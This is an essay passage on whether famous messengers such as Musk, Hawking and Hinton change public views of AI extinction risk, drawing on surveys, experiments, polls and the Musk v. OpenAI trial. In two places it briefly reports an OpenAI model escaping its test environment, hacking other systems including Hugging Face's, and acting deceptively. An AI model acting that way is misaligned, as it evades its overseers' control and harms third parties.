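Journalists could still lead with executives even when scientists headed the list of signatories. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the signatories "industry professionals" and named Altman first, then Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, then Geoffrey Hinton, the only academic of the three. But this time the businessmen ran the laboratories that the pause letter had asked to stop, so nobody could accuse them of trying to slow OpenAI down from outside.

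The statement brought together people who had disagreed about the pause. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Statement on AI Extinction*, someone who had signed the pause letter preferred the new text in some respects. The commenter wrote that a short list of public figures was easier to verify, and that a simple sentence made it easier to build a broad coalition and keep the debate on the subject. The commenter was particularly pleased to see the philosopher David Chalmers and the environmental writer Bill McKibben on the list. This was a supporter's opinion, so it is little evidence of how sceptics or the general public received the statement.

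Even if the statement got a warmer reception, the order of the names would be only one possible reason. The pause letter ran to several hundred words and included a deadline, a technical threshold and a dozen proposals, any of which could put somebody off, while the statement contained no policy. The statement also came after two months of public argument about the letter, and in the same month that Hinton left Google. Altman had not signed the letter in March, when it would have stopped OpenAI from training its next model. He could sign the statement in May without harming OpenAI, and he would have had the same reason to sign whoever came first on the list.

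## Do famous warners make the public take AI risk more seriously?

The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement listed scientists first among the signatories, which makes most sense if people judge a warning partly by who gives it. Psychologists call this judgement *source credibility*. It depends on expertise, meaning whether the audience thinks the speaker knows the truth, and trustworthiness, meaning whether the audience thinks the speaker will tell it. An audience can credit a speaker with only one of these. Someone might believe that Musk knows a great deal about AI but suspect him of exaggerating, or think that Hawking was honest but knew no more about AI than other physicists.

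In a classic 1951 study, the Yale psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. Some students read that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written an article about atomic submarines, and others read that it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. The respected sources changed more minds at first, but a month later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument better than who had made it.

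### The missing experiment

A researcher could run the same kind of test on AI risk. The researcher would randomly assign people to read the same paragraph of warning under Musk's name, a scientist's name or no name, then ask everyone the same questions about how dangerous AI is. Because only the name would differ, any difference between the groups too large to be luck would be a *messenger effect*, a change in belief caused by the speaker.

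The unsigned version is essential because, without it, a gap between the Musk and Geoffrey Hinton versions could mean that Hinton had persuaded people or that Musk had put them off. The researcher would also need nearly 1,600 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 50% to 55%.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether famous warners make the public take AI risk more seriously. That is surprising, since it would be fairly cheap to run and people have argued about Musk's effect on the subject for more than a decade.

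*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts, giving each one of four readings at random. Russell and Bill Joy each wrote one, and a third was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth, a WIRED article that avoided existential risk altogether, served as a baseline. This design is better suited to testing how experts react to different arguments, which was its purpose, than to comparing authors. Each author wrote his own text, so comparing Russell's effect with Aschenbrenner's also means comparing two arguments.

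### A Musk video and a Hawking clip

The closest thing to a direct comparison of Musk and Hawking is a December 2022 survey described in *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023). Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of AI risk, surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. Each group saw one media item. One group watched a video of Musk titled "I Tried To Warn You", another watched a CNN clip about Hawking's warning, and others read articles or watched the YouTuber PewDiePie. Before and after, participants ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it.

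On average, AI moved up the ranking or entered it for 40% of participants, with a range from 26% for the weakest item to 64% for the strongest. The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Some items probably worked better than others, because the gap between the best and the worst was 38 points, while ten equally persuasive items would typically produce a gap of about 21 points in groups this small.

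It is harder to say why. Commenting on Otto's summary, Geoffrey Miller thought the CNN clip had been especially effective, perhaps because people regarded Hawking as a genius and did not find him politically divisive, "unlike Elon Musk or PewDiePie". Another commenter, Jakub Kraus, disagreed. He pointed out that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had no remarkable effect, and that both items mentioned Musk. After the first 80 seconds, the CNN clip is mostly an interview with James Barrat, a documentary film-maker and author, and Kraus suspected that Barrat was a very good speaker. If he is right, the best result attributed to Hawking was largely due to Barrat, whom few viewers would have recognised.

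The study also had no comparison group. Participants answered the same questions before and after a frightening video, so they could have guessed what the researcher hoped to see. They came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. Peter Wildeford, another commenter, warned that its users are unusually liberal and educated and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

Georgiadis's organisation, the Existential Risk Observatory, repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items, and published the results in *AI x-risk in the news*. An item from The Economist did best, raising awareness in 52% of its audience, and two from Fox News did worst, at around 30%. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade more people. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with 55% and 62%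 in the two Fox groups. It also noted that the CNBC, CNN and *Time* items featured well-known people or professors, which might also explain the difference.

The gap may be due to chance, however. If all seven items were equally persuasive, groups of 50 would still typically produce a gap of about 19 points, and the actual gap was about 22. The Fox video also raised people's estimates of the chance of extinction about as much as The Economist did.

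A speaker who isn't famous can change an audience's views. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about why advanced AI might kill everyone, then took questions from a moderator who presented opposing arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

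The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and one of the researchers was the speaker. They already thought the risk was far higher than most AI researchers do. Still, the newcomers' views shifted most, and a celebrity's endorsement ought to matter most to newcomers. Soares changed their minds with an argument that took an hour, while Musk usually had only a sentence in a headline.

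### Scientists and journalists as messengers

Economists have run a controlled experiment on whether the messenger affects people's views of AI, although it was about energy and pollution. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI helps the environment, that it harms the environment, or nothing. They credited each message to a scientist for some readers and to a journalist for others. Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Those who read nothing gave it 8.5 on average. The table shows how the other groups' ratings differed from that average.

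| Message | Credited to a scientist | Credited to a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the message moved people by 20 to 30 points, while changing the messenger made a difference of about two points at most. The messenger mattered for only one of the outcomes they measured, how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it. They cite an earlier experiment by Hafner and others on household heating, in which four messengers differed in knowledge and trustworthiness, the two components of source credibility. The messenger made no difference in that experiment, but the wording had a substantial effect.

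The experiment is good evidence that a scientist's name adds little to a factual message about AI, but weaker evidence about Musk. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had some scientific authority. Neither messenger was famous, and readers had no reason to feel strongly about either of them. The claims were also fairly ordinary, and readers have less need to know who is telling them that data centres use a lot of electricity than who is telling them that a machine may wipe them out.

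*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation that tested different emotional appeals about extinction on 1,200 Americans. The dissertation concluded that fear and the credibility of the message, which is different from the credibility of the speaker, did most to raise their sense of risk. Convincing people that regulation would work seemed even more important for winning their support for it.

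### Taking Musk's name out

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives a more direct hint about Musk. It reports on focus groups that the opinion research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial as they come to like it more or less.

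In its July script, Engagious told participants to worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies that make the technology, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August round, the full story emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with that story. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm reported a "sizable persuasive effect" among both liberals and conservatives.

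The test can't show whether Musk's name had weakened the message. The writers replaced the names with a real event, so the August script had much better evidence as well as different messengers. They also replaced an unpopular argument that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Engagious tested the three executives together, so Altman's name may have weakened the message instead of Musk's. It also does not give the size of the groups, and focus groups are usually small.

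The firm did not test a script with neither the names nor the incident. Such a script might have done even worse in July, which would mean the executives' names helped a little. The result is more useful as advice to campaigners, because it shows that an incident persuades some people who are unmoved by a list of worried executives. The executives' failure to persuade also did limited damage, because participants in July supported all six of the safety policies in the script whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

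### The reasons people give for disagreeing

If famous warners put many people off, some of those people ought to mention it when they explain why they reject the warning. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a 2023 survey in which Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, and why. In the organisation's earlier survey, 59% had agreed and 26% disagreed. This time 31.2% disagreed, and the researchers sorted the comments from those who disagreed by theme.

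The most common objection, made in 36% of the comments, was that other things mattered more. Many people thought it absurd to compare AI with nuclear war, or said that climate change would kill them first. Another 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, though some accepted that it was dangerous in other ways, and 21.6% said it was not a threat yet. In 8.8% of the comments, people expected humans to keep AI under control. Only 2.9%, about ten people, dismissed the idea as science fiction.

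Distrust of the speakers is not among the themes. The closest published comment is "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies," a mild complaint about the speakers that would apply to Hinton as much as to Altman.

This is only modest evidence against the idea that large numbers of Americans rejected the warning because of who had signed it. The one-sentence statement names nobody, so respondents had little reason to mention its signatories. People are also poor judges of why they believe things. Someone who dislikes Musk may find an argument weak because he made it, and then sincerely report that the argument is weak. Musk had not signed this statement, and the same exercise with the pause letter, presented as the press presented it, might have produced a very different list.

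### Whom people say they trust

In polls that ask more directly about trust, experts who don't work for AI companies usually come first. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults published by FLI, respondents most trusted university researchers and international bodies for guidance on AI safety. Researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists also ranked high. Sanchis, whose firm also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries in 2026, found that academics were the most trusted voices on AI and chief executives among the least, although chief executives got far more press coverage.

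The gap is smaller in Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), based on 2,036 interviews. It found that 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to make sure AI has proper guardrails, 50% trusted the companies developing it and 42% trusted federal agencies. Two years earlier, in a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll*, 82% said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Trust probably didn't recover that much in two years. People may well think better of "technology companies" than of "tech executives", and asking about executives regulating AI encourages people to say no. The think tank that commissioned the YouGov poll also favours a cautious approach to AI.

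Trust in scientists is not uniform either, since it differs by party, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026).

People are not necessarily more persuaded by a group they say they trust more, so Bengio and Russell may not persuade the public better than Musk, even though these rankings seem to favour them. Sanchis found academics more trusted than journalists, but Brodeur and colleagues found the two about equally persuasive. People can also worry about AI without having a messenger they trust. In the Bryson Gillette survey, one in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, as did 30% of those very concerned about AI's long-term impact. In the YouGov poll, the voters who strongly distrusted technology executives mostly agreed with a warning that several such executives had just signed. Three in four Democrats and Republicans thought AI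 could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

All these questions were about types of people, but Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) asked about Musk himself and recorded 1,087 adults answering aloud. The pollsters quoted his 2017 speech to the governors, in which he called AI "a fundamental existential risk", and his claim that it is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads. Then they asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. A majority did not, yet Slingshot reported that the warnings "landed with many respondents". Several people remarked, without prompting, that he was building the thing he warned about. A significant minority thought his intelligence and track record made him better qualified than most.

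Many people, then, will accept a warning from someone they wouldn't put in charge. The poll can't show how many took the warning more seriously because it was Musk's, as everyone heard it with his name attached. The majority against him may also be inflated. An earlier question in the published list is about his chatbot Grok producing sexualised images of women and children, and answering that first would probably make people view him less favourably.

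Slingshot Strategies also found that people's opinions of Grok depended less on the product than on how they already felt about its owner, Musk. Those feelings could easily affect what people think of his warnings too, which is the best reason to doubt that the experiments with anonymous scientists and journalists apply to him.

### A hearing or a laughing stock?

People disagreed early on about whether the celebrities were helping. Some thought they drew attention to the subject that it would not otherwise have had. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, studied Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 and found that users mostly linked AI with existential risk. This link became popular after the last quarter of 2014, when Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon and Hawking warned about AI in a BBC interview. They concluded that experts' public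 statements had driven the change, rather than any actual disaster.

The timing is persuasive, though Bostrom's book had also come out that summer. Neri and Cozman were also measuring what Twitter users talked about, and a tweet mocking Musk's demon remark links AI with existential risk as much as one agreeing with him. Later writers have overstated the finding. *My Boss the Computer* (2021) cites it as showing that Hawking and Musk could change how people evaluate the risk, which is a bigger claim than saying they changed what people talked about.

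On a more pessimistic view, fame made the concern look silly. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to "alarmists" who had warned of an AI apocalypse, and singled out Musk and Hawking. The name likened them to the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, although Musk built rockets and electric cars and Hawking spoke through a computer. Hawking's scientific reputation did not spare him, so having scientists as well as billionaires give the warnings did not prevent this kind of mockery.

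Some people on Musk's own side were uneasy too. In May 2015, while FLI was still choosing which projects to fund with his money, Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, complained on its website that the media "relentlessly focuses" on Musk, Hawking and Gates. She referred readers to the blogger Scott Alexander's review of prominent AI researchers' views. Alexander had found that the sceptics and the worried researchers wanted almost the same thing. Both wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem, and neither wanted panic or bans. People who knew the debate only through the celebrities or the award would have missed this agreement.

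*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested Lanier's old objection that talk of doom distracts people from nearer problems, and found no such effect in three experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments varied the story people read but did not test whether it mattered who told it.

The more hopeful of the two accounts has more evidence for it, at least if a hearing means attention. The pause letter again drew much more attention to AI risk, and *Why They're Worried* (2023) credits it with making the risks "almost as mainstream as AI itself". But the attention did not change the public's views very much. In December 2022, eight years after Musk and Hawking gave their best-known warnings, Georgiadis asked her participants to name three possible causes of human extinction, and only about 7% mentioned AI before being shown anything. By April 2023,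 after months of ChatGPT in the news and a few weeks after the pause letter, the figure was about 12%, although the first sample was partly Dutch and the second was all American.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public on AI, report similar disappointment in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Internet searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British government's AI summit. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and jobs and children did best. They attribute this to the message itself, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see nothing in their own lives that resembles a machine takeover. If so, a better-liked messenger would have had similar trouble. But ten months after they wrote, Jacob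 Coxon's resignation showed that the message could reach an enormous audience without a celebrity to deliver it.

There is less evidence that the ridicule did harm. The Luddite Award reflects one think tank's opinion, and by 2023 only a handful of the people who rejected the extinction statement called it science fiction. If the mockery did discourage anyone from taking AI risk seriously, it was more likely officials and researchers with reputations to protect, and none of these pollsters asked them.

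## Does a business interest in AI discredit the warning?

Several people told the Slingshot pollsters that Musk was building the thing he warned about. Critics of the AI companies go further and argue that people should discount the warning, because someone who sells AI stands to gain if people believe it could overpower humanity.

The seller could gain through hype, a point Emily Bender made about the pause letter. Investors and customers may pay more for a product that sounds powerful. The seller could also gain through *regulatory capture*, in which a firm or industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Suppose a government responds to the warnings by making every developer pass safety tests that cost $50 million. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford them, but a start-up might have to give up, leaving the big company with one fewer rival.

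An executive who warns about AI only to impress investors has no use for a law and will probably lobby against one, while an executive hoping for regulatory capture needs the law to pass. Executives' actions on particular bills are therefore better evidence of their motives than their statements about extinction.

### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows how much the argument can prove. All the numbers in this example are invented.

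In a hypothetical set of 1,000 new technologies, 200 are dangerous and 800 are harmless, so without further information each has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A salesman who profits from alarm warns about 95% of the technologies, whether or not they are dangerous. An owner also profits from alarm but takes some account of the facts, so he warns about 95% of the dangerous technologies and 80% of the harmless ones. An employee will lose her shares in the company if she speaks, so she warns only when she feels sure, as she does about half of the dangerous technologies and 5% of the harmless ones.

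| Speaker (invented numbers) | Warnings about dangerous technologies | Warnings about harmless technologies | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesman, who warns regardless | 190 | 760 | 20% |
| Owner, who leans towards warning | 190 | 640 | 23% |
| Employee, who pays for warning | 100 | 40 | 71% |

A business motive is a reason to ignore what someone says, but not to believe the opposite. The salesman's warning is useless as evidence, so a listener who put the chance of danger at 20% before hearing it should still put it at 20% afterward. The chance would fall only if the salesman warned more readily about harmless technologies than about dangerous ones, and hardly anyone accuses the AI executives of that.

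Although the employee misses half of the dangers, her warning raises the listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 20% to 71%. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before his shares vested, had a claim to be heard for the same reason.

By the same arithmetic, an executive who would call AI safe whatever the facts were gives nobody a reason to relax. The owner keeps quiet about 170 technologies, only ten of which are dangerous, so a listener learns more from his silence than from his warnings.

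Real speakers are harder to classify, because nobody can observe what Musk would have said if AI were harmless. The example also applies only when the listener has to take the speaker's word. When Musk told the governors in 2017 that competition stops any company from slowing down alone, they could check the reasoning for themselves, and it would have been just as sound or unsound coming from someone with no business interest in AI.

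### What Musk's warnings cost him

Musk invested in AI before he became famous for fearing it. Besides Vicarious, he was an early investor in DeepMind. *马斯克说AI是人类最大生存威胁，真有这么夸张吗？* (选购思维课, 2026), an AI-generated column on a Chinese finance site, cites this in his defence, arguing that he sees the danger because he has been so close to the technology. The column is unreliable on details. It says he put $1 billion into OpenAI, but he testified under oath that he put in $38 million. Still, the defence is common and has some merit, since investors do see things that outsiders don't. It supports his expertise, though, and doesn't answer the suspicion about his trustworthiness.

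When Musk likened developing AI to "summoning the demon" in October 2014, Google already owned DeepMind and he had no AI laboratory of his own to promote. He had little to gain from frightening people, and a few months later he pledged $10 million for safety research. His early warnings are the hardest to explain as self-interest, so they are good evidence that he meant what he said, although a sincere outsider can still be wrong.

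OpenAI, which Musk founded in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, also cost him money at first. It was a non-profit, and he received no shares for the $38 million he gave. He has said he wanted a counterweight to Google after its co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over a machine that might be able to feel.

Musk's business interest became harder to separate from his fears in 2017, when OpenAI's founders discussed adding a for-profit company to raise more money. Brockman and Sutskever proposed a structure in which Musk would have held a bare majority and each of them 11%, according to Local News Matters, a Californian news site. Altman later testified that Musk had at first wanted 90% of the shares and had always wanted a majority. None of these plans went ahead, and Musk left in early 2018.

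Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, described Musk's farewell meeting with the staff in testimony summarised in KTVU's *Live updates*. He said Musk wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) very fast because he was afraid of what somebody else might do with it. Achiam told him this sounded reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues afterwards gave Achiam a golden trophy of a jackass inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety", which Dario Amodei presented.

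Achiam owns a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million, so his story also calls for caution. If it is accurate, Musk may be both sincere and greedy, rather than one or the other as people usually assume. A man who believes that AGI will decide the future of humanity, and trusts nobody else with it, has a strong reason to want 90% of the shares. A real fear that also serves his interests would be more worrying than hypocrisy.

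The pause letter of March 2023 deserves the most skepticism of these warnings. Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada that same month, and it had no system yet that a pause could delay. Musk gave up nothing by signing, and a pause might have held OpenAI back while he hired engineers. That skepticism applies only to his signature, not to Yoshua Bengio's or Stuart Russell's.

### SB 1047 and a disclosure law

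A better test came in August 2024, when Musk endorsed SB 1047, a California bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down. They could have been taken to court if they neglected these duties and a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill. Musk wrote on X that it was a difficult decision and would upset some people, but that California should probably pass it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

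The bill would have applied to Musk's own company, xAI, which was building a huge computing centre in Memphis that summer and was clearly heading for models above the threshold. Regulatory capture doesn't fit well either, because the threshold spared small companies, and the largest ones, which capture is supposed to benefit, were fighting the bill. The burden on xAI also weakens the cynical reply that Musk, who was suing OpenAI by then, would have welcomed any law that burdened it, since this one would have burdened both companies in the same way.

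This position comes closer to the employee's warning in the example than any other Musk has taken publicly since he founded xAI. But it was only a post on X, and because of the veto he never had to comply.

xAI has been less welcoming towards another Californian law, which requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. It asked a federal court to block the law, the court refused, and the company appealed. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes the state's reply. Someone could consistently support a law against catastrophes and oppose one about data, particularly if the data are a trade secret. Still, Musk told the governors in 2017 that government should begin by gaining insight into the state of AI research, and his company is now in court to keep some of that insight from the public.

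### "I can't do anything to stop it"

Musk was still warning about AI in late 2026, but he had largely stopped asking anyone to prevent the danger. In July, he told an interviewer to "enjoy the ride". The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) points out that he recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face.

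In August, Musk told the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding software that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control. SpaceX's AI division, he said, therefore had to build it before anyone else did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, relayed the remarks from the technology publication The Information and asked why it matters who builds such AI first if nobody will be able to control it.

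Musk gave a partial answer in October, in an interview with his biographer, Walter Isaacson. He said there was some probability that AI would threaten humanity's existence, but that he could do nothing to stop it. He had decided to take part rather than watch because it was more interesting and he might be able to influence AI's direction. Lenta.ru's *Маск назвал искусственный интеллект экзистенциальной угрозой для человечества* (2026), a Russian news report on the interview, adds that he hoped his involvement would lead to safer AI. That makes sense if whoever builds an AI first can give it good goals before it escapes control. But every laboratory can say the same, and Musk himself told the governors that the problem was a race in which each competitor hopes to be the good one.

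Колиниченко (2026) notes in *Маск*, another Russian report on the interview, that Musk had also supported the idea of slowing AI development. He may well support a slowdown and still build as fast as he can until everyone agrees to one. Bill Gates takes a similar position on a global slowdown, but he isn't running a company that competes to build AI.

Musk's estimates of the danger are loose. Senator Ted Cruz said in September that Musk had told him the chance of AI destroying humanity was 10% to 20%, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). On 1 December Musk told the American magazine Tablet only that the chance was not zero, according to *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026) on the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网). The two statements are compatible, but almost anybody could agree that the chance is not zero.

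Musk gives up very little by making these recent warnings. In 2014 he wanted somebody to supervise the people building AI. By 2026 he was building it himself, and at Cursor he used the danger as a reason for his own staff to hurry. He may still believe in the danger, but his word on the subject is less credible than it was in 2014.

### The tobacco comparison

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes the business-motive argument against the whole AI industry. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making. American cigarette manufacturers met in 1953, he writes, and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Other industries copied them. He argues that AI executives have found a new method, which is to draw attention to a much larger future harm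 instead of disputing the harm their products already do.

Kayser-Bril points to the timing. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. Then Musk and other executives called for a moratorium that none of them observed. Before that, he says, official lists of AI risks in Washington and Brussels did not include the collapse of society. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that the companies had designed in the United States. Some months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

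Kayser-Bril thinks Musk had used the technique before. In 2013 Musk promoted the hyperloop, a system of passenger capsules that existed only on paper, and Kayser-Bril believes he did so to stop California's plans for a high-speed railway. He thinks it more likely that the AI executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they held a secret meeting, as cigarette makers did in 1953.

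This is a serious argument, and he is right that executives can use distant dangers to make present ones look small. But he treats the executives as the source of the warnings, although Bengio and Russell advised on the pause letter and Musk did not. The letter also did not obviously help the companies escape regulation in Brussels. FLI supported the AI Act, a dozen members of the European Parliament responded to the letter by asking for rules on the largest models, and the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 contains such rules. The experiments with 10,800 people that found no distracting effect also count against his argument, although they measured the concerns of ordinary readers and he is mainly worried about politicians.

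His best detail, that the nuclear industry always played down the risk from its reactors, may even help the other side. Companies normally play down the risks of their products, and most of the big technology companies have done so with AI. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has probably earned more from AI than any other, compared the technology to a microwave oven. If talk of extinction were good for business, these men would have a strong reason to join in.

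Mark Zuckerberg seems to have thought Musk's warnings about AI were bad for business. When he invited Musk to dinner in 2014, he hoped to persuade him to tone them down, according to *Genius Makers* by the journalist Cade Metz. Zuckerberg was afraid lawmakers would think companies like Facebook were about to do the world harm.

The timing of Altman's statements also supports the defenders. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023, when OpenAI had become very valuable, he was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the coming age of AI doesn't mention extinction. If the warnings were hype, we would expect them to have grown louder as the company had more to sell.

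Critics can repair their argument by limiting it to start-ups. Nvidia and Amazon already had plenty of money and customers, but OpenAI in 2015 needed donors and top researchers, and it attracted both by promising to make a dangerous technology safe. Critics can then argue that OpenAI became less interested in the danger once it had investors to satisfy and legislators to fear. Altman's public statements fit that account about as well as they fit a sincere change of mind.

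The business motive explains quite well when executives raise the danger and when they drop it. It is much worse at explaining where the warnings came from, since Russell and Hawking were giving them without a business interest in AI.

### Musk v. Altman

In the spring of 2026 a court in Oakland, California, heard three weeks of evidence about Musk's motives. He had sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024 for turning a charity into a for-profit company, and later added Microsoft as a defendant for helping them. He claimed they had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed, the conversion undone, and up to $134 billion in damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

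Musk's lawyers tried to keep xAI's business out of the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), writing that Musk's "credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue". She allowed evidence about how xAI was organised and how far it competed with OpenAI, but not a separate trial about the company.

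Musk, the first witness, testified at the end of April that the way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people who wanted to make money from it. He later conceded that xAI was a for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, didn't dispute that AGI was dangerous but, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), spent hours suggesting that Musk worried more whenever somebody else was in charge. When Savitt asked about OpenAI's "safety card", a common name for the document in which a company reports its safety tests, Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" Musk also said he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said the meeting was about that.

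The next day Savitt had Musk confirm that Tesla, SpaceX, xAI and his brain-implant company Neuralink were all for-profit businesses, and that xAI had not released its newest models as open source. He also raised the offer Musk and a group of investors made for OpenAI's assets in February 2025, which suggested that Musk might have run them for profit himself. When Savitt asked why he had never started a non-profit to pursue AGI, Musk replied, "I did. I created OpenAI. Why would I create another one?" The reporter for Piedmont Exedra considered this Musk's best answer of the cross-examination.

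It was a good reply, but it doesn't explain xAI. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked the jurors in her closing argument whether a man who really believed that only an open-source non-profit should pursue AGI would have launched his company as a for-profit. Musk could have answered that he had tried a non-profit and lost it. He could also have said that after 2019 nobody could raise enough money for AGI through donations, but OpenAI had used that same excuse for changing.

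The defendants' motives were not clearly better than Musk's. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo read to the jury from a journal that Brockman kept in 2017, when the founders were arguing about OpenAI's structure. Brockman had written, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" By the time of the trial his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, and he had put in no money for it. Molo asked whether he had given the extra $29 billion back to the non-profit, and Brockman eventually admitted that he hadn't. Several former colleagues also called Altman dishonest. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman in turn accused Musk of wanting both profit and control, and of wanting his children to inherit that control.

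Musk had tried to show that he wasn't after money. His lawyers told the judge that he would give any damages to OpenAI's non-profit foundation. The judge replied that he could drop the claim or pursue it on the understanding that the money would be his. When Molo told the jurors in his closing argument that "we are not asking for money", she rebuked him sharply out of their hearing and then told them that Musk was seeking damages. Giving away $134 billion would have been strong evidence that he was sincere, but xAI would still have profited if its main rival had lost its leaders and its corporate structure.

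### No extinction in court

Russell was Musk's only expert witness on AI itself. Before the trial he submitted four opinions: that AI is powerful and transformative, that it carries substantial risks unless people learn to control it, that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue AGI anyway, and that the risks could become catastrophic. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude him altogether. She found him well qualified, since he had studied AI for nearly fifty years, and admitted the first three opinions but excluded the one about catastrophe.

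Her reason concerned estimates of the risk to humankind. At a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI's lawyer argued that Russell had put this risk at 1% to 3% a year for ten years, which would add up to between 10% and 26% over the decade, without any scientific basis. The lawyer also feared that jurors would start worrying about their own families, according to an earlier report by Local News Matters. Musk's side replied that Russell had only cited industry leaders' estimates, not adopted them. This reply made things worse for Musk's side, because an American court doesn't let an expert simply pass on what other people have said. The judge also thought the figures were more likely to prejudice the jury than to inform it.

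A scientist's warning ran into trouble in court partly because it relied on executives' guesses. Journalists rely on similar guesses, without facing cross-examination, when they list famous people's estimates of the probability of doom.

Molo believed that the ruling still allowed Russell to mention the danger without a number. The order partly supports that reading, since its reasoning is all about probabilities. On 30 April he produced a slide that referred to a catastrophic event, OpenAI objected, and the two sides argued about it before the jury came in. "We all could die because of AI," Molo told the judge, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). He found it ironic that a company that claimed to care about AI safety wanted to keep this from the jury.

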